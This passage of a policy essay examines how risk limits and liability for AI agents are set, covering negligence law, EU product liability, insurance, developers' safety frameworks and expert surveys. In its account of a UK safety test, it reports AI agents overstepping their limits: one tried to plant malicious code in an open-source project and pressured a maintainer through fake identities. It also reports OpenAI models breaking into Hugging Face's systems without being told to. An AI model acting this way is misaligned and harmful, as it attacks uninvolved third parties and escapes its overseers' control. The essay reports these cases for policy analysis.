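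The method doesn't combine the answers into a score, and Hermansson and Hansson leave open which theory of fairness to use. A later version, in Hansson (2018), *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, includes a search for ethically problematic combinations of roles. The shop is a likely example, because its owner decides and benefits while the woman is only exposed to the risk. The owner has little financial reason to protect her, though whether she should have a right to refuse is a separate question.

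### Strangers exposed by a safety test

In July 2026 a government safety test put people who had no part in it at risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well agents could solve a computer-security exercise. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

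In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it reported that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

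The institute set the test conditions. Governments, developers and the public stood to benefit from knowing what the models could do. The maintainers shared that benefit only as members of the public, yet they had to deal with the attack without warning. If they had accepted the code, the project's users could have been exposed too.

AISI writes that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Profit can't explain AISI's decision. The maintainers had the strongest reason to ask for a review but didn't know there was anything to review. AISI later contacted the people affected and announced live monitoring of its tests and tighter controls on internet access.

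### Paying a fifth of the loss

A company that profits from an agent has a further reason to accept too much risk. When the shop's agent changes prices, a human review of each change costs $0.50 and prevents an average loss of $0.68, so the review is worthwhile. The $0.68 figure is based on the full $50,000 loss from a badly wrong price. Suppose the shop sells other firms' goods on commission, so it bears only $10,000 of that loss and its suppliers bear the other $40,000.

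The review is still worth $0.68 to everyone together but only $0.14 to the shop, so the manager skips it. Across 5,000 price changes a year, the shop gains $1,820 on average and its suppliers lose $2,720. She has applied the review rule correctly to the shop's own money, so better training in risk management wouldn't change her decision.

The human review would pay for itself only if the shop bore at least 74 percent of the loss. The automatic check stops far more mistakes, so at the same price it would be worth buying even if the shop bore only 12 percent. Making a company pay for part of the harm it causes can therefore be enough to get it to buy safeguards, if good ones are cheap.

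### Is anyone responsible?

A court can shift a loss only onto somebody who is responsible for it, and some philosophers have argued that nobody may be responsible for a loss caused by an autonomous machine. Clatterbuck and colleagues trace one version of the argument to Robert Sparrow. In this version, neither the developer nor the user is responsible, because neither controls what an autonomous agent does. The agent isn't responsible either, because it isn't the kind of thing that can bear moral responsibility. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

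Clatterbuck and colleagues think that most of these gaps disappear once people stop treating the agent as acting alone. They borrow an example from Sven Nyholm, in which an adult plans a bank robbery and sends in a child with the gun. The child does most of the work, but the adult started and supervises the robbery, and so bears most or all of the blame. Developers and users likewise design, instruct and supervise an agent, so they share responsibility for what it does.

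How much responsibility the user and the company each bear depends on who was supervising. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two crashes from 2016. In one, a Tesla hit a truck. If the person in the car had been told to watch the road and take over when needed, it could make sense to hold that person accountable. In the other, a Google self-driving car hit a bus. Google's own engineers were monitoring how its cars performed, and the company accepted some responsibility.

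A developer can exploit this by naming a supervisor who has no real chance to supervise. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that federal investigators said would probably have prevented the crash. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The investigators said the probable cause was the test driver's distraction and also criticised Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

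Permission prompts can shift blame in the same way. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to avoid liability by making users approve an agent's plans at the last second. In their view, approval is a genuine endorsement only if the user has enough information and attention to understand what the agent is doing and why. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands. Such approval is poor evidence that the user chose the risk and a weak reason to excuse the company that designed the prompt.

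### Paying for carelessness

Negligence law can return a loss to whoever caused it. In California, people must pay for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. American courts sometimes decide what care requires with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm times its severity. The formula is much like the shop's review rule, except that it counts everyone's losses. A shop that skipped a $0.50 review worth $0.68 would be careless by this test and might have to repay its suppliers.

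However, negligence law leaves much of the remaining risk with the victims. A shop that uses the automatic check and every other precaution worth its cost is not negligent. Its agent will still post a badly wrong price about once every 18 years, and the suppliers will bear their share of the loss.

Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Assembly Bill 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Plaintiffs must still prove their case, and defendants can still present evidence that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

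Foreseeability will matter a great deal with agents, because they sometimes do things that nobody has seen before. AISI writes that the behaviour in its test went beyond what it had anticipated. In July 2026, a company in the same position might have argued in court that it could not have foreseen such behaviour. That argument would be much less convincing now that AISI has published what happened.

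In at least one decided case, a company was held liable for what its AI told a customer. Air Canada had to pay a bereavement refund that its chatbot had promised, even though the airline's policy did not allow it. As Clatterbuck and colleagues recount, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. A Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and was "responsible for all the information on its website".

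That case was fairly easy because the customer knew whose chatbot it was and the loss was financial. Harder cases are coming. During internal security tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that by September OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question.

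Some lawyers want the company to be liable for harm whether or not it was careless. American law already imposes this strict liability on people who carry out ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues for extending strict liability to advanced AI because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. This would move the residual risk from the victims to the company. It would also give the company a reason to consider how much work its agents do, since every extra action adds to the damages it can expect to pay.

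Strict liability also has drawbacks. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' markets. Developers may well prefer to provide their customers' services themselves if they have to pay for those customers' mistakes.

### Defective software in the European Union

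The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will apply a form of strict liability to software that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

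Most people couldn't prove a defect in an AI model, so the directive makes it easier. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court requires it. They must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. It can't reduce what it owes by blaming a third party, such as a man who tricked the agent into revealing an address.

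The directive still leaves out much of the harm an agent could do. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of private data. The suppliers could not use it to recover their $40,000. Disclosing an address doesn't count either, because the data isn't lost or corrupted. The woman could claim if the stranger injured her or if the fear caused a medically recognised illness. Otherwise she would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

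The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, although the deployer chooses an agent's permissions. A shop that buys a finished agent becomes liable as a manufacturer only if it changes the product substantially, and choosing among settings that the manufacturer foresaw would not normally count. The developer may then pay for harm that came from the shop's choice. This gives the developer a reason to limit the dangerous settings it offers, but it doesn't give the shop a reason to avoid them. A shop that builds its own agent on a rented model may count as a manufacturer, and the model's developer may be liable too if the model was defective.

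A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could cover many of the worst flaws in a new model. Member states may drop it, and Finland will continue to do without it, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law with less than four months left before the deadline. The German parliament followed in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress at the time of Reed Smith's review.

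The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability act, while a leading centre-right member answered that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

### Moving the loss by contract

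Companies can also use contracts to decide who pays. A developer may require the shop to cover any claims, or promise to cover the shop. Clatterbuck and colleagues praise Google for promising to take on the legal risk if someone sued users of its Duet AI tool over copyright. Either term can improve incentives if it puts the loss on the company best able to prevent it, but in practice the larger company may have more power to refuse the loss.

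Terms that pass risk to users are harder to defend. Clatterbuck and colleagues think Air Canada could probably have avoided paying if it had warned customers that its chatbot might be wrong, but that it would have lost their trust. Such a warning might not work everywhere. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

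Liability to third parties is simpler because they haven't agreed to any terms. The gift's recipient never saw the shop's terms, and the maintainers had no agreement with the institute. Under the EU directive, companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, but they can still agree among themselves who ultimately pays.

### What insurance can and can't do

Most countries require drivers to insure themselves against injuring others, so that an injured pedestrian can collect even from a driver with no savings. Insurance for AI agents could protect the people they harm in the same way. How that insurance affects safety depends on how insurers price it.

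Suppose the shop insures the full loss from badly wrong prices. The insurer should expect to pay $25,000 a year without the automatic check and $2,750 with it. If it charges every shop the same premium, the manager has no reason to spend $2,500 a year on the check. If the premium matches the expected loss, the check lowers her premium by $22,250. The insurer would then in effect set a threshold by charging more for riskier permissions.

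To do this, the insurer needs to know how often agents fail, which can change with every new model, and it needs failures to be mostly independent. Suppose 1,000 shops with the check pay $2,750 each, and then a flaw in the model they share gets past the check and costs each of them $50,000. The insurer would owe $50 million, or about eighteen years of premiums. It may respond by capping its payments or excluding such losses, which would leave the shops and their victims exposed to the worst case. Reed Smith advises companies to look for exclusions and to compare their existing policies with the new European rules. Product liability, cyber and professional policies may each cover part of what an agent does, and a deployer could find after an accident that none of them covers it.

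### Would full liability make thresholds unnecessary?

The White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). A good argument for this approach is that if companies had to pay for all the harm their agents did, each would buy every safeguard that was worth its cost, and no regulator would have to set a numerical risk threshold. A shop manager who uses an agent knows far more about its errors than an official does, and she can change its permissions the same afternoon she finds one.

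Current law does not yet fully make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Experts whom Stanciuc cites doubt that American law covers rogue agents, and *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to fix this. But even a perfect liability law would not fully compensate victims when companies can't pay, when victims can't tell whom to sue, or when money can't repair the harm.

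**Insolvency.** Suppose the shop is worth $100,000, and its agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $10 million of harm to other people. The expected harm is $10,000 a year. The owner can lose no more than the shop, so his own expected loss is only $100 a year. He would turn down a safeguard that removed the danger for $1,000 a year, even though it would prevent ten times that much expected harm. The EU directive allows member states to compensate victims of insolvent companies from special schemes, but this doesn't change the owner's decision. Compulsory insurance could change it, but whoever decided how much cover to require would have to estimate much the same risks as a regulator who sets a threshold.

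If a shop's agent gives a stranger a woman's address and he finds her, she may never learn how he got it. Companies may not know what their agents have done, either. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Suppose that wrong prices harm only the suppliers, and that they trace one loss in ten to the agent. The automatic check prevents an average loss of $4.45 per price change, but it would save the shop only about $0.45 in damages, so the shop would skip the check if it cost $0.50. Courts could correct for this by multiplying damages by ten if they knew how many cases went undetected, but awards that large would bankrupt more defendants. Some agents may also have nobody behind them to sue, as Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate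 liability can work*.

If a court awards $2 million for a death, while the government values preventing one at $14.2 million, the company responsible has reason to spend only about a seventh as much on prevention as the government would want. Higher awards would correct the incentive, but no award can compensate the person who died. Liability would also give companies no incentive to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

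Liability may well be enough when an agent issues a wrong refund or quotes a wrong price, because the losses are small and financial, and the victims know whom to blame. A public limit on refund errors would add little. The case for a public limit is much stronger when an agent could cause a death or do more damage than its deployer could pay for.

Public limits can also make it easier to prove liability. Under the EU directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If the law set a maximum rate at which agents could disclose private addresses, an injured woman could trigger this presumption by showing that the agent had exceeded it. Without such a limit, she would have to convince a judge of how much safety she was entitled to expect. The judge would then be choosing a threshold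 for a single case, after the harm had happened.

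## Who sets thresholds for AI agents today

Developers, deployers and governments could all set limits on an agent's risk before it hurts anyone. In practice, developers decide which model abilities call for extra safeguards, deployers get advice on choosing a limit, and governments mostly tell companies to choose their own. The main frameworks and laws in force at the end of 2026 don't specify how often an agent may lose someone's money or send an address to the wrong person.

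### What developers fix

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, or in other ways. Most used capabilities and published their thresholds in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks.

Such a framework is a set of if-then rules. The company lists a few catastrophes, such as a biological attack, and identifies the abilities a model would need to make each one much easier. Meta's framework, for example, describes a model that can break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. The company tests new models for these abilities. If a model has one, the company should add safeguards, such as filters against misuse or tighter security around the files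 that contain the model, before going further. If it can't make the safeguards good enough, it should stop.

None of these steps requires an estimate of how many people the model will harm, but the company still accepts some level of risk when it decides which abilities are dangerous and which safeguards are enough.

The rules also apply only to very large harms. The online shop's agent could send out a thousand customers' addresses without coming near any of these thresholds, because writing an email isn't a dangerous ability. The developer's framework therefore leaves the shop to manage its own most serious risk.

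### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks. The researchers carried out the assessment for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, using 65 criteria they wrote based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion, from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment, and weighted the criteria by importance.

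Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so every company could have scored much higher by adopting commitments its rivals had already made.

Companies did especially badly on defining a risk tolerance. Only three scored above 10 percent:

| Company | Harm its framework aims to prevent | Score for defining a tolerance |
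|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | 22% |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | 13% |

No company set a risk threshold that combined a severity with a probability. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm, but a reader can't tell whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of it each year or only 1 in a million. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and set no acceptance criteria for models that might act against their developers' intentions. That danger is especially relevant to agents, and the twelve companies' safeguards against it were their weakest, with a median score of 6 percent.

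Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance, while Google DeepMind scored 10 percent for mentioning research and industry forums. Executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", although the company's board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided.

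Some companies also tied their standards to their rivals'. In the version of its policy that the researchers scored, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Google DeepMind added a similar provision in the third version of its framework. If several companies reason this way, one careless developer can lead them all to loosen their limits.

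The assessment covers what companies wrote rather than what they do, so a company that manages risk carefully but publishes little would score low. It also gives credit for having a process even if the process is bad. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the assessment, also led the paper that the criteria come from, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The low scores for risk tolerance still matter even if internal practice is better, because outsiders can't check a company's decisions against a tolerance they can't see.

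Frameworks change often, and sometimes they become vaguer. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that substantially sped up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The third version refers only to substantial acceleration "from historical rates". In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many of its commitments. Neither company clearly explained why. In February 2026, Anthropic released a third version of its policy that dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, and it explained its reasons at length. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for the May 2025 version, which the new one has replaced.

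### What deployers are told

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST asks them to decide on a risk tolerance and write it down, but doesn't prescribe one. Koessler and colleagues say the framework gives little guidance on how to define or use a tolerance. The shop's limit of 300 wrong refunds a year would meet NIST's request, as would a limit of 3,000.

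NIST's decision not to set a threshold is reasonable, because no single number could suit everything its guide covers, from music recommendations to medical diagnosis. But many organisations may lack the information to choose their own thresholds well. Ziosi and colleagues report that most don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. For example, a shop can't set a limit for disclosures to people who falsely claim to have bought a gift if it has never considered that someone might do this.

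Singapore has a framework written specifically for AI agents. The digital ministry's January 22 announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), called it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. Under the framework, organisations should begin by assessing and limiting an agent's risks. The factors to consider include the agent's access to sensitive data and how much error its field of work can tolerate, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework Practical Guidance for Market Entry*.

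A manager who followed this advice would give the shop's agent more freedom with refunds than with addresses. Unlike NIST's general guide, the advice helps her rank her risks and points her to settings she can change, but she still has to choose the $50 limit herself.

Singapore updated its framework for AI agents on May 20, 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes new case studies and advice on systems with several agents, agents supplied by other companies, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. Automation bias matters for any deployer that relies on human approval, since Anthropic's testers approved many dangerous commands.

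The framework is voluntary. However, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built or bought them, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. A deployer that ignores the framework may have a harder time defending itself after an accident.

### "Judged to be acceptable"

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to reduce the risk from each hazard, and the system's overall risk, until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't say what level is acceptable, and in most cases the provider makes the judgement.

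The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that answers a shop's email, but it would cover one that screens job applications. The provider of the screening agent would have to decide how many good candidates the agent may wrongly reject.

An amendment has given that provider more time than the original law allowed, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the detailed standards companies were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

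Separate EU rules for the general-purpose models that most agents run on have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Developers can show how they comply by signing a code of practice. A company that signs must define measurable tiers of risk based on its model's capabilities, explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. It must also give its risk framework to the EU's AI Office.

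The code doesn't set the risk tiers, so two companies could sign it and accept very different risks. But each has to justify its criteria to an official who can compare them with its rivals' criteria. Most companies did less than this in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. Britain's rule for self-driving cars is firmer because Parliament chose the standard, which is a careful and competent driver.

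### Voluntary agreements

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers don't have to take part (Associated Press in Newsday, 2026). Three months later, the framework for these reviews was still confidential, so the public could not know what threshold, if any, the government had for dangerous models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework.

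On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

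Controls and audits can make a company keep to its limits without making those limits stricter. For example, the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored committed the company to outside reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could therefore confirm that the right people signed off on a release without asking whether the risk was too high. Unless the January standards also include a limit on risk, the accord will let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

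California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law could also encourage companies to make vague promises, since a court can more easily fine a company that promised to keep an attack's success rate below 1 percent than one that promised "appropriate" safeguards.

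International agreements have so far not set numerical thresholds either. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the text contains no common limits on risk and no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

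### The case for a number

Koessler and colleagues think companies should start experimenting with numerical risk thresholds, and that regulators should eventually define them. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also let a company compare different kinds of danger. A company that sets separate capability limits for hacking and biological knowledge may unknowingly accept ten times as many expected deaths from one as from the other.

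A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong motive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and setting a numerical risk threshold in advance makes that harder. A regulator that sets such a threshold can also let companies find the cheapest way to meet it, instead of prescribing safeguards that may be out of date within a year.

A main argument against numerical thresholds is that the risk estimates are poor. Few serious incidents have happened, so analysts rely on models and expert judgement. Developers know what their systems can do, while governments know more about the terrorists and criminals who might use them. One way to counter artificially low estimates is to divide the work among several assessors. For example, one could judge how much a model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps the attacker release the pathogen.

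Regulators also cannot simply copy a limit from another industry, because existing limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable probability ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

They therefore propose using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator allows a new model to add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a cyberattack that costs $1 billion. The developer estimates that 20 criminal groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack, and that none could succeed without it. The model then reaches the limit if each attempt has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, and it needs safeguards if the chance is higher. If the safeguards block nine attempts in ten, the developer can release a model that gives each remaining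 attempt up to a 1 in 2,000 chance of success.

The calculation shows which facts matter, but its result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 200 groups tried instead of 20, both limits would have to be ten times stricter. No practical test can distinguish a model that gives criminals a 1 in 20,000 chance from one that gives them a 1 in 2,000 chance. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the limit might oblige a company to run more tests or notify a regulator instead of automatically blocking the release.

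This objection applies mainly to rare catastrophes. Risk estimates are most reliable for frequent, minor harms such as wrong refunds, where a public limit is least needed.

A threshold also needs a baseline against which to measure risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting only the risk that a new model adds, and measuring it in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. But they warn against including in the baseline the dangerous systems that competitors are expected to release, because each company could then behave recklessly on the expectation that others would.

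### What experts want

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts in government, business, universities and civil society who should set thresholds. Of the 379 people they invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part and rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
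|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The present arrangement is close to the two options experts liked least. This may be partly because they strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They wanted input from the people most affected (1.04), but were less keen on involving the general public (0.66).

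They gave modest and almost equal support to choosing the number by expert opinion, limits from other industries, or cost-benefit analysis (all about 0.6). They were neutral about inferring acceptable risk from everyday behavior, as the 85th-percentile rule does (−0.02). They were also evenly balanced on whether a system that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically stay off the market (0.00).

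Koessler and colleagues' central proposal is that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds. Experts outside the private sector tended to agree (0.70), while those inside it were neutral (−0.08). The lack of enthusiasm in the private sector is a practical obstacle because companies would have to carry out the policy.

These averages have some bias. Jonas Schuett co-wrote both the survey and the paper with Koessler. Respondents weren't asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and most of the people invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. The result on who should decide probably still holds, because the gap between panels and companies is 2.5 points on a scale that spans only four points.

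### Have developers taken over the decision?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) accuses AI developers of deciding how much risk is acceptable when that decision belongs to the public. Both authors work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. They rely on Chauncey Starr, the engineer who tried to infer acceptable risk from accident records. Starr also held that in a democracy experts should only measure a risk, and society's representatives should decide how much of it to accept.

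They argue that no such decision exists for AI because governments and international bodies haven't agreed on how much risk to tolerate. They say developers and AI safety organisations have set their own tolerances instead, and have justified looser standards by citing an arms race with China and speculative dangers. They worry most about military systems, where a looser standard could lead to civilian deaths.

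Critics also object to AI companies' use of the term "safety case", which engineers use for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A nuclear operator can make that argument because it has a risk limit to meet. An AI company that uses the term without such a limit sounds as though it has met a nuclear standard, when it may not have met any standard. The assessment by Stelling and colleagues supports this objection, since it found no company that had shown in advance that its safeguards would keep risk below a stated tolerance.

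Developers can fairly reply that somebody has to decide whether to release each model, and that governments at the Seoul summit encouraged companies to set their own thresholds. Even a poor written limit gives critics something to dispute. Governments' record on nuclear safety is also weaker than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. The US regulator was still developing numerical safety goals in 1983, about 25 years after the country's first commercial reactor started up.

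That reply justifies a provisional limit but not a vague one. Even if a company had to choose the limit because nobody else would, it could still state a probability, publish its reasons and ask for comments. Almost none of the twelve companies had committed to seeking outside views on its risk tolerance, although doing so would have taken little effort and wouldn't have delayed a release.

### The regulator defines the harm, the firm sets the limit

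British financial regulators define intolerable harm and let each firm set its own limits on disruption, an approach that could suit AI agents. Since March 2022, banks, insurers and some other financial firms have had to identify their most important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption that its users and the financial system could tolerate. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the regulators, describes intolerable harm to customers as harm from which they can't easily recover. Each firm decides how much disruption would cause such harm, and its board must approve a written justification that the regulator can ask to see.

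Suppose a bank finds that some of its customers couldn't buy food if their cards stopped working for more than a day. It sets a tolerance of 24 hours and tests whether it could restore card payments in that time after a severe but plausible failure, such as a cyberattack. If a rival with similar customers chooses 72 hours, the regulator can ask why.

The bank assumes that a cyberattack has happened and works out how much harm would follow, much as road engineers do with crashes under Vision Zero. It therefore doesn't have to estimate how likely an attack is, and that estimate is the weakest part of a numerical risk threshold for AI.

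For agents, a regulator might define intolerable harm as a financial loss that a customer can't recover, or a disclosure that puts someone in danger. The shop would then set its own limits and test them against an overnight failure. Its agent sends about six emails an hour. If a flaw put a customer's address in every email from midnight, and nobody looked until nine, the agent would expose more than 50 addresses. The manager could hardly call that tolerable, so she would need an automatic way to stop the agent, or an agent that can't see addresses.

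A regulator would struggle to check every shop this way. Financial regulators already supervise the firms they ask for impact tolerances, but no agency has a similar relationship with every business that uses an agent. The approach would be more practical for developers and large deployers such as hospitals and banks. Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on a similar idea, in which governments set the outer bounds and companies set their own thresholds within them. The average response was neutral (−0.03), which could mean that most had no strong view or that they were split.

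### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that leading developers agree on how far AI may surpass human ability. The limit would rise only after developers had shown that their safeguards were adequate for the next step. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about what comes next is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so an agreement would set a minimum that no model could go below until developers had met the conditions.

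Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he gave the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. It would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it a better agent without making it better at predicting text.

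A shared limit could help keep companies from relaxing their safeguards because their rivals have none, since every company that signed would have to stop at the same point. But it would control how fast models improve, not how much harm an agent may do at work. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree on the limit among themselves, although the surveyed experts objected more strongly to companies setting thresholds alone than to any other arrangement.

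## What would make the choice legitimate

Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals agreed on a sensible limit, someone whom a model harmed within that limit could ask what gave the companies the right to choose it for her. The woman whose address the shop's agent gave to a stranger could ask the shop's owner the same question, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than his employees did. Philosophers have proposed several answers, which support different ways of setting a threshold.

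### Asking everyone first

Requiring consent from everyone put at risk is the simplest answer, and it works well for a surgeon, who can ask the patient. On a road, it would give every pedestrian a veto. Someone who drives across a city puts thousands of people at slight risk, and any one of them could forbid the trip. One resident could keep ambulances off his street even if his neighbours needed them.

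Someone who has to walk to work has no real alternative to using the roads, so if using them is tacit consent, that consent means little. The woman didn't even know that the shop had an agent.

Hypothetical consent is what people would have agreed to if asked. Most people would probably accept ordinary traffic in return for ambulances, buses and deliveries. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract, so it can't bind anyone. The important question is whether people would have had good reasons to agree. The shop's owner is badly placed to imagine the woman's reasons, because he pictures a customer who likes quick replies, not one who is hiding from a violent former husband.

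### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who co-developed the three-role model of risk, starts instead from everyone's right not to be put at risk by others. In his view, others may override a person's right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Two drivers endanger each other, for example, but both gain from being able to drive. People can also exchange different risks, as when a man accepts the danger from a nearby factory and the factory's workers accept the danger from his car.

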